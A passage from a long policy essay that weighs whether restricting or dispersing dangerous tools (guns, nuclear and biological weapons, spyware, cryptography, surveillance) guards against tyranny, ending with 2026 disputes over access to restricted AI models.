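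The Kurdish fighters of 1992 were much the same people as those of 1988, with similar weapons, but they were safe because the Iraqi government could no longer use its aircraft against them. They still needed their rifles to run checkpoints and hold towns, which foreign pilots could not do.

A defender of private arms can fairly reply that Iraqi law required a licence, and that a regime with informers everywhere could make sure its supporters got the most and the best guns. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that the number of guns in a country is a poor guide to how free its people are to use them against the government.

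### Libya after 2011

Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years and allowed few civilians to own guns. People rose against him in February 2011 and broke into his arms depots. They were close to losing Benghazi, their main city, when Western aircraft began bombing his forces in March. The rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Advocates of dispersal can count this as a success for an armed population, though the population armed itself only after the revolt had begun and had Western air support.

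The fighters then kept their weapons. The new government had no army able to disarm them, so it paid them. About 250,000 men registered for pay as former rebels, several times as many as had probably fought. In 2013 gunmen surrounded ministries until parliament passed a law banning many former officials from public life. Later that year one group kidnapped the prime minister for several hours, and another killed more than 40 people who had marched to demand that it leave Tripoli. Militias from Misrata had already driven everyone in Tawergha, a town of perhaps 40,000, from their homes because they thought the town had supported Gaddafi. By mid-2014 the country was in a second civil war.

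Libyans had briefly been much freer. They held a fair election in 2012, and Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on their liberties, raised Libya from "not free" to "partly free" for two years before lowering it again. An optimist could argue that the trouble was the lack of a state rather than the number of guns. Acemoglu and Robinson would agree that people need a state strong enough to control private violence, but such a state is hard to build once thousands of armed men stand to lose their income and power to it.

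### Guns and freedom in 59 countries

Case histories can mislead because people on each side pick the ones that suit them. Kopel and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing estimates of private gun ownership in 59 countries with ratings of political and civil liberty, corruption, economic freedom and prosperity. They sorted the countries into five groups by guns per person. Freedom House's scale runs from 1, the freest, to 7.

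| Group | Guns per 1,000 people | Freedom House rating | Freedom from corruption (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most guns | 448 | 1.36 | 7.44 |
| Second | 180 | 2.83 | 5.33 |
| Third | 121 | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| Fourth | 64 | 2.96 | 4.37 |
| Fewest guns | 20 | 2.25 | 4.54 |

The most heavily armed countries were the freest on average. This pattern did not hold among the rest, where the countries with the fewest guns were freer than those in the middle.

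The averages depend heavily on a few countries. Ten of the 11 countries in the top group have perfect scores for liberty: Germany, Canada, Sweden, France, Norway, Uruguay, Italy, Switzerland, Finland and the United States. The eleventh is Yemen. All ten except Uruguay are among the world's richest countries. If we instead split the list of 59 at the median country, Pakistan, and leave it out, each half has 19 free countries, 7 partly free ones and 3 that are not free.

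Kopel and colleagues found statistically significant links between having more guns and less corruption, more economic freedom and more prosperity across countries. They report no such link with political rights or civil liberties, the outcomes closest to tyranny. When the United States is excluded, the link with prosperity is no longer significant and the link with economic freedom is only weakly significant. They defend including the United States because, if guns affect freedom at all, the effect should be clearest where people own the most guns.

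The larger difficulty is reverse causation, which Kopel and colleagues discuss at length. Rich people can afford more guns. Honest officials issue licences without asking for bribes, which may be why Germany ranks 11th in gun ownership despite its strict laws. Gun owners in a democracy can vote for politicians who leave them alone, as Canadians did in 2006. Any of these would make gun ownership and freedom correlate even if no gun had ever protected anyone from a government. Kopel and colleagues also suggest that a peaceful gun culture may teach self-reliance, but they don't measure this effect.

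The study's gun counts are also rough. A household survey in Serbia implied that people owned 750,000 guns, although they had legally registered more than a million and the total was probably near two million. People who fear their government have the most reason to hide their guns, so undercounting may be worst in the least free countries, which would make armed countries look freer than they are. The study left out Iraq and Serbia, which both had high estimated ownership, because they lacked the necessary economic ratings. Adding them to the highest-ownership group would worsen its liberty rating from 1.36 to about 1.8, which is still better than any other group's.

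In *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification*, the political scientist Pepinsky (2012) made a similar comparison using an index of state terror, which covers abuses such as political imprisonment and killing by officials. He also found that countries with more guns tended to suffer less state terror, although the United States did not do especially well. The title of his post is a warning that such a comparison can prove little.

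These comparisons do count against the opposite claim, that widespread gun ownership generally leads to tyranny or chaos, since Norway and Switzerland have many guns and are stable democracies. A better test would follow many countries over time and check whether repression rose after governments restricted guns, accounting for wars, coups and changes of regime. Nobody seems to have done this convincingly, partly because most dictatorships lack good yearly figures on gun ownership.

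### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Another test of whether people need weapons against a tyrant is how rebellions without them have fared. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a country. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

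Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to numbers. The average nonviolent campaign had around 200,000 active participants and the average violent one about 50,000. Old people, parents and cautious people will join a strike or a boycott but not a guerrilla band. Soldiers and officials also become reluctant to shoot at a large crowd, because it contains their relatives and neighbours. Five years after a successful campaign, a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy if the campaign was nonviolent and under 6% if it was violent.

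Critics have pointed out that people don't choose violence at random. They often take up arms after peaceful protest has failed, or against rulers who would simply shoot protesters. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are soft regimes, which lose to 70% of campaigns of either kind, and hard regimes, which lose to 15% of either kind. If 70% of nonviolent campaigns but only 20% of violent ones face soft regimes, the success rates are:

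- nonviolent: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 15% = 53.5%
- violent: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 15% = 26%

These rates are almost the same as those in the book, even though the choice of method makes no difference in the example. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for factors such as the type of government and its military strength, and nonviolent campaigns still did better. But no adjustment can capture everything rebels know about their own rulers.

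The list of campaigns may also undercount failed nonviolent ones, because historians notice a civil war whether or not the rebels win but can easily miss a peaceful movement that the police broke up in its first month. Many of the campaigns that count as nonviolent also included people who threw stones or burned police stations. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots, which are neither armed rebellion nor nonviolent protest, tended to precede political liberalisation in undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004.

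Governments have also become better at defeating protest. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, down from about 65% in the 1990s. The success rate of armed campaigns fell further, to about 8%. Chenoweth blames the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success on smaller crowds, too much reliance on street marches instead of strikes, and rulers who have learned to watch activists online and provoke them into violence.

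These figures don't measure private gun ownership, so they can't rule out that a peaceful movement might do better in a country where the police know that people have rifles at home. They do show that many rulers have lost power to peaceful movements, and that taking up arms has a poor record even among groups desperate enough to try it.

### How rulers got ahead of their subjects

Armed rebels may be losing more often because governments' weapons have improved faster than the ones people can keep at home. Orwell suspected this in 1945, and Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested a version of his idea in *Jumping the Gun*. They traced when 29 military technologies useful for repression reached each independent country between 1820 and 2010. These include the breech-loading rifle, which a soldier can reload quickly while lying down, the machine gun, and the combat helicopter.

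These weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. A ruler could import machine guns long before his country had the factories, schools and middle class that usually go with demands for a vote. Hariri and Wingender found that fewer transitions to democracy followed where such weapons arrived.

Part of the reasoning, according to a popular summary in Scientia, is that an autocrat with cheap and effective weapons needs less money and fewer loyal men to stay in power. He therefore has less reason to offer people representation in return for taxes or military service, as some European rulers had to. This is an earlier form of the danger Forethought sees in AI, which could let a ruler depend on far fewer people.

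The result depends on a difficult statistical step. Autocrats who fear a revolt may buy more weapons, so weapons and repression could be correlated even if neither caused the other. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect whether a country becomes a democracy only through how many weapons it has. *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, a replication paper, identifies where this could go wrong. The result might change if the technologies were weighted differently, a few countries or periods might account for the whole effect, and the instrument might be weak or linked to democracy in other ways.

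The study examined the weapons that governments acquired and did not compare countries that let civilians own guns with countries that didn't. But it gives some support to the deterrence model's idea that a new tool can leave people worse off if it improves suppression more than resistance.

### When private guns have protected people

Cases where a threatened group did have guns suggest that the weapons mostly gave it more time. The outcome then depended on whether anyone used that time to help.

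| Place | Who attacked | Who came to help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colfax, 1873 | White paramilitaries with a cannon | Federal troops, a week late | Massacre |
| Van, 1915 | Ottoman troops with artillery | The Russian army | The quarter held out |
| Musa Dagh, 1915 | Ottoman troops | The French navy | Over 4,000 people escaped |
| Urfa, 1915 | Ottoman troops with artillery | Nobody | Nearly all killed or deported |
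| Warsaw Ghetto, 1943 | German troops | Almost nobody | Nearly all captured or killed |
| Bogalusa, 1965 | The Ku Klux Klan | Federal courts | Attacks declined |
| Southern Iraq, 1991 | An army with tanks and helicopters | Nobody | Tens of thousands killed |
| Iraqi Kurdistan, 1991 | The same army | Foreign troops and aircraft | Self-government |

These are well-known events, not a random sample. The table also leaves out any attacks that private guns deterred. Deterrence is most believable against neighbours, mobs and local officials, who risk their own lives for a limited gain and have no artillery. It is less believable against a national government, which can send other people to fight.

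Switzerland is the favourite example of deterrence on a larger scale, and Kopel and colleagues credit the well-armed Swiss with discouraging a Nazi invasion. But Switzerland had mobilised more than 400,000 men in 1939, and they served under officers with a plan to defend the Alps. These troops were much more like Madison's militia, which had state governments to direct it, than like a population of individual gun owners. Switzerland was also useful to Germany as a trading partner.

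Relative power does not by itself decide who wins. The more lightly armed Taliban took Afghanistan in 2021 from a government that the United States had equipped for 20 years. They had a refuge in Pakistan, and their strongest enemy, the United States, could go home, which a dictator fighting in his own capital usually can't do. Their victory did not make Afghan women freer.

On the whole, the balance of force between the two sides and the prospect of outside help explain these outcomes much better than how many people owned guns. Iraqis owned a great many guns under one of the worst governments in the world, while the Dutch own very few and have one of the best. A general gun law in a country whose army has tanks probably changes the balance between citizens and the state only slightly.

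The laws and orders that came before the worst violence disarmed particular groups. Mississippi disarmed Black people and let white people keep their guns. The Ottoman government disarmed Armenians, and the Nazis took weapons from Jews a few months after making it easier for other Germans to buy them. Each measure left a minority weaker against its neighbours as well as against the state, and the neighbours often did much of the killing. Selective disarmament is therefore a better warning sign than strict weapons laws for the rest of the population.

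## What has happened to tools reserved for governments

Guns are an awkward test of access restrictions because private individuals in most countries have always owned some. Governments have kept, or tried to keep, a few other tools almost entirely to themselves. For each one, we can ask whether outsiders got it anyway, what the permitted holders did with it, and whether wider access would have led to better results.

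### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for restriction. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Nobody has found evidence that a terrorist or criminal group ever had a nuclear weapon.

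The worst known leak of nuclear weapons technology went from one state to others. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Private smugglers have had less success. In 1994, police in Prague caught a group with nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than a bomb needs. The restriction has succeeded in large part because this material is scarce, a barrier Bostrom removes in his story about easy nuclear weapons.

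Governments with nuclear weapons have done a great deal of harm with them. In 1945 the United States, then the only nuclear power, killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American tests exposed Marshall Islanders to fallout, and Soviet tests exposed villagers in Kazakhstan. But no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has used one to put down a revolt. A ruler who bombed his own capital couldn't go on governing from it. Keeping nuclear weapons from citizens therefore does little to weaken their protection against their own government, unlike keeping encryption from them.

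The restriction has done more harm in relations between states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to get any. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up its weapons in 1994 in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons and might not have been able to use them, but other governments have noticed that it was invaded after giving them up.

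Power is even more concentrated inside some of the nuclear states. The American and French presidents can each order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force discharged him. Supporters of sole authority say that a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack, which is a reason to let one person order retaliation but not a first strike.

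In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states might make the world safer, because even reckless leaders become cautious when a war could destroy their own cities. Scott Sagan replied that armies, not rational leaders, look after the weapons, and that armies make mistakes. One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it, and a badly wired alarm in Wisconsin sent pilots running to aircraft with nuclear weapons on board. An officer stopped them on the runway.

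For Waltz to be right, each nuclear state must become less likely to use a weapon as the number of such states grows. As an invented example, suppose each state has a 0.1% chance per year of using one, by accident or on purpose. Nine states would have about a 36% chance of at least one use in 50 years, and 25 states would have about a 71% chance. For 25 to be as safe as nine, each would have to cut its risk by nearly two thirds. Deterrence might reduce the risk of deliberate attacks that much, but it does nothing about faulty alarms. Even Waltz was arguing for more nuclear states, not for private ownership.

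### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was meant to bind governments as well as everyone else. Its members promised not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but appointed no inspectors to check. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, signed it, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes an effort that employed tens of thousands of people.

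In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. Foreign scientists couldn't investigate properly until 1992, when the biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city. Two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from the victims. The team found that nearly all of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

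By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. So one of the ban's own sponsors violated it for about twenty years, and the rest of the world learned the details mainly from a defector.

Letting outsiders into Soviet laboratories might have restrained the government, but giving pathogens to the public would not have. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared. Biological weapons would be harder to inspect for, because a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines and can destroy the evidence quickly.

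Restriction also depends on the people a government trusts. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

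Part of the case against Ivins was a genetic match between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in his care. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed that evidence in 2011. It found that the match was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish their origin. The council did not judge the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

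If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax, the restriction kept it from the public but not from the attacker, who needed access to do his job. Prosecutors suggested that he wanted to save his vaccine programme by frightening people. The government responded to the attacks by paying for much more research on dangerous organisms. Only governments and approved laboratories could hold these organisms, but by 2008 nearly 15,000 Americans had permission to handle them.

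Private groups did less harm with disease in the same decades. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and all of them recovered. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons failed. These cases are few and their outcomes were lucky. They also date from a period when such weapons required rare skills, which Amodei fears AI could supply.

### Pegasus

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner tapping on anything. Its operator can read messages, track the phone's location and turn on its microphone. NSO has long said that it sells only to vetted governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. The Israeli government must also license each export.

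As far as anyone knows, the restriction to government customers has kept Pegasus from private buyers. It came close to failing, though. In 2018, Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the code and offering it for $50 million. The person he approached told the company.

Governments have repeatedly abused the spyware Pegasus. The most detailed evidence comes from Poland, where voters replaced the government that had bought it. Prosecutors allege that the state used it to monitor 578 people between 2017 and 2022 (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*). Some of them may have been real criminals. Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus* gives a narrower count of 44 injured parties and nine suspects, including former heads of the police and of three other agencies. One known target was Krzysztof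 Brejza, an opposition politician whose phone was hacked during the 2019 election campaign. Law and Justice, the party then in power, denies wrongdoing and says that courts authorised every use. A parliamentary commission found that the agency running Pegasus never got the accreditation it needed.

The Polish inquiry also suggests that a government that buys a secret tool may not know who else can use it. Prosecutors said in October 2026 that NSO had kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones, and that the Polish agency lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts (Smalley, 2026, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*). Donald Tusk, the prime minister, claims that NSO had full access to what the agency collected. NSO has always said that it can't see its customers' data. But *Donald Tusk spune că israelienii din spatele programului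 spion „Pegasus” au avut* (Antena 3, 2026) notes that investigators have not shown publicly whether NSO ever looked at the data.

In Thailand, police told a court that they had bought an early version of Pegasus for drug cases and stopped using it in October 2020. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed Pegasus infections on the phones of at least 30 Thais between that month and November 2021, according to The Thaiger's *เพกาซัส คืออะไร แค่รู้เบอร์โทรก็เจาะมือถือได้* (2026). Most were activists, academics, lawyers and charity workers involved in pro-democracy protests. Citizen Lab did not name the agency responsible, but if the police were telling the truth, someone else was using Pegasus in Thailand.

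Popa (2026) reported in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* that someone used Pegasus to hack a member of the European Parliament's committee on spyware while the committee was investigating the spyware. Starks (2026) reported in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that Citizen Lab announced its first confirmed infection of the year in September 2026, among activists in Serbia.

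These cases can't be used to estimate what share of Pegasus's use is abusive, because journalists and activists send their phones to Citizen Lab and drug traffickers don't. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexican officials had used Pegasus to help catch the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán. But the cases do show that selling such a tool only to governments doesn't ensure that it is used only against criminals.

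Courts have moved slowly. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for sending Pegasus to about 1,400 WhatsApp users. NSO argued that it was not liable because its customers choose the targets. Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in California, rejected that argument in late 2024 and ruled that NSO had broken American hacking law, as Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reported. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in 2025, which Hamilton cut to about $4 million. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO said the order could force it out of business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and has appealed against all three rulings.

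In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the order by sending malicious links to fewer than ten people, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon. Judge Hamilton refused in October to hold the company in contempt. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the links, because publishing them would help other spyware makers, and she found the remaining evidence insufficient, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. She also refused because the order barred NSO from creating new accounts but not from using old ones, according to Dreid (2026), in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*.

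In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, according to Rijtano (2026) in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*. Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who had been spied on with Predator, had waited almost five years for a ruling.

Selling Pegasus to everyone would be worse, since jealous husbands and blackmailers would buy it, so the dispersal argument doesn't hold up well for the spyware itself. But wide access to the means of detecting it has helped. Apple warns people when it thinks spyware has targeted them, and in 2021 Amnesty International published free software for finding traces of Pegasus on a phone. The shift argument holds up well here, because the restriction left the tool with people who abused it.

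### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers that ran Microsoft Windows, for its own spying. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency did not tell Microsoft about the underlying flaw for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Nobody has publicly established who they were.

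In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and locked their files for ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and, by a White House estimate, did $10 billion of damage.

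The NSA kept EternalBlue to itself for years, until a leak made it available to everyone. The known harm came from the leak rather than from the agency's own use of the tool, although the agency's targets were secret and outsiders cannot check whether that use was harmful. The people who did the most damage with EternalBlue after the leak worked for other governments. A plan to restrict a dangerous tool to one government has to allow for theft by foreign states, which have more money and patience than ordinary criminals.

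Whether the agency should have told Microsoft sooner depends partly on how often someone else finds the same flaw. If outsiders rarely do, keeping it secret exposes the public to little danger until it leaks. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), used different data and put the figure at 15% to 20%. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within five years would be about 25% on the lower estimate and 56% to 67% on the higher one.

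Earlier disclosure would not have prevented all the damage. WannaCry struck two months after the patch came out, and its victims were people who had not installed it. More of them might have installed it if they had had five years instead of two months. The American government has a procedure for deciding which flaws to report, and in 2015 the National Security Agency said it disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because the few flaws the agency keeps may be the most dangerous.

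### Cryptography

Governments tried for decades to keep strong cryptography to themselves, and most people are better off because those efforts failed. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The agency told nobody outside the intelligence world. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the same basic idea in 1976. GCHQ didn't disclose its earlier discovery until 1997.

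The United States classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. By the 1990s they could usually sell abroad only products with short keys of about 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and an eavesdropper can try every possible one until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the work. Suppose a computer could try every 40-bit key in an hour:

| Length of key | Time to try every key |
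|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 hour |
| 56 bits | 7.5 years |
| 80 bits | 125 million years |
| 128 bits | 35 billion trillion years |

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to decrypt a message from an exported version of the Netscape web browser, using about 120 ordinary workstations. So US export rules left foreign customers with protection that a university could defeat. They also weakened some Americans' protection, because companies didn't want to make two versions of every product.

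The export rules also didn't always keep encryption software inside the United States. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. During the investigation, his supporters published the program as a printed book, because the export rules didn't cover books and people in Europe could scan the pages.

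In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise that would let companies build phones with the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key using a method that the National Security Agency had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with a warrant could get both halves of the permanent key, combine them to decrypt the call's key, and listen.

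The Clipper chip was an early example of limiting what the holder of a surveillance tool could do with it, since no single agency could listen in alone. But the same government held both halves of the key, outsiders couldn't examine the encryption method, and few foreigners would buy a phone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could trick the chip into encrypting calls without giving police a usable copy of the key. Hardly anyone except the government bought the phones, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

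That year a committee of the National Research Council, several of whose members had seen classified evidence, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm. Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and courts began to treat computer code as a form of speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export most products with keys of any length after a single review.

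Strong encryption then became ordinary. It protects card payments and medical records as well as dissidents' messages, and in 2016 WhatsApp turned it on for a billion users. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed why people might want protection from their own governments, by revealing that the National Security Agency had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. Encryption would have been only a partial defence, because it hides what people say but usually not whom they call.

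The old restriction on encryption kept doing harm after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that more than a third of secure websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could force a visitor's browser to use them. Systems built to give the police access have also attracted hackers. In 2024 American officials said hackers working for China had broken into phone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messages.

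Criminals have benefited too, though it is hard to say how much. American courts authorised 3,576 wiretaps in 2013, and investigators reported that encryption had kept them from deciphering the messages in nine. This undercounts the problem, since police don't ask to tap conversations they know they can't decipher. The FBI overstated the problem when it said that it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones in a single year. It admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once, and the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

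Police have found other ways to read encrypted messages. French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and by 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Child abuse is a harder case, because the evidence is often the messages themselves. An American clearing house for companies' reports of child abuse images received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before. Part of the fall came from a change in how it counted reports, but it also blamed the spread of encryption, and some of the missing reports would have led police to a child.

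Even so, wide access worked out better than restriction would have. Serious criminals could already get PGP in 1991, so the rules mostly kept strong encryption from people who wouldn't go looking for it. Encryption also doesn't give anyone the means to attack a city, whereas a pathogen might.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments can gain the most from a tool without keeping it for themselves. They buy facial recognition from companies that also sell it to shops and banks. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened when Chinese police bought it.

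"AI-tocracy" combines nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It divides the data by quarter and by prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large county or city. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. About 18 extra incidents (one standard deviation) were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations). Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

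A booming city might have had both more protests and more money for police technology. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used weather such as thunder or heavy rain, which can affect whether people protest on a particular day but shouldn't otherwise affect police budgets. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of weather that best predicted local unrest, including on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather helped to explain led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That figure depends partly on how the software randomly splits the data, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24, closer to the simpler estimate.

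It was harder to find out whether the technology then reduced protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. So Beraja and colleagues compared how much weather that favours protest raised unrest in different prefectures. It raised unrest by about a quarter less where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. The reduction was at least half where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

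Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and a police force that buys more software may also be harsher in other ways. This is less likely because facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did a history of past unrest. The count of incidents comes from news reports, so if police also became better at keeping reporters away, the true reduction would be smaller than measured. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

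A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. Forethought fears that governments will need fewer people to keep control, and this is a small real example. Within two years of winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than expected, many of them for commercial customers, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. The government's fear of protest therefore helped to produce better surveillance technology for others to buy.

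Protesters can use facial recognition too. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, a programmer demonstrated software that could identify riot police behind their masks. But protesters have no network of street cameras, no national database of faces and no power to arrest anyone. In the deterrence model's terms, the tool improves suppression much more than resistance, so citizens are worse off when everyone has the software than when nobody does.

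### Surveillance in democracies and dictatorships

China is a dictatorship, and a democracy might use the same tools more carefully. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems under different kinds of government. It uses contracts, audits, leaked documents and press investigations to follow each system through ten stages, from the idea to its current state, and looks for features that help a government coerce people, avoid accountability or single out a minority.

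| System | Where | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read vehicle licence plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in the street | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detect welfare fraud | The city dismantled it |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Suggest people as military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
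| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flag residents as security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognise faces in the metro | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ sharply between democracies and dictatorships, but found many of them in both. Officials combined databases that other departments had built for other purposes. Laws left gaps for the police or the army. Formal human checks did little in practice. The Israeli army says analysts verify each target Lavender suggests, but journalists reported that some spent only about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

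Governments did not need advanced technology to commit abuses. In Xinjiang, authorities have collected enormous amounts of data about the Uyghur minority through cameras and phone checks, but they used fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for metro rides. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They also detained former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun.

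The study can't show that democracies abuse surveillance as much as dictatorships do. Sania and colleagues chose only six systems, which differ greatly in scale and purpose, and they looked for features that enable abuse without measuring those that prevent it. The outcomes were also very different. Amsterdam's officials shut down SlimmeCheck after finding in tests that it wrongly flagged immigrants more often and performed worse than the existing process, while nothing comparable happened in Xinjiang.

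Flock Safety's cameras complicate the argument for putting powerful tools in many hands. Shops, residents' associations and police forces in thousands of American communities own them, and no single authority runs the network. Owners share what they record with local police, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws that limit the use of licence-plate data. Officers must give a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague for auditors to tell what they were looking for. Sania and colleagues conclude that scattered ownership makes the network harder to regulate or dismantle, because each participant can say that someone else is responsible.

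## Who gained and lost access to restricted AI models in 2026

Very few organisations could get access to the strongest AI models of 2026, whereas thousands of American communities have been able to buy Flock's cameras. Anthropic chose the first users of its Mythos models. The US government then stopped it from adding more users, and later ordered it to cut off foreigners. Parts of an American spy agency also lost access for a time.

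The government was also fighting Anthropic over what the armed forces could do with the models they already had.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the armed forces used Claude on classified systems. They reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

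The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop the exceptions, and it refused.

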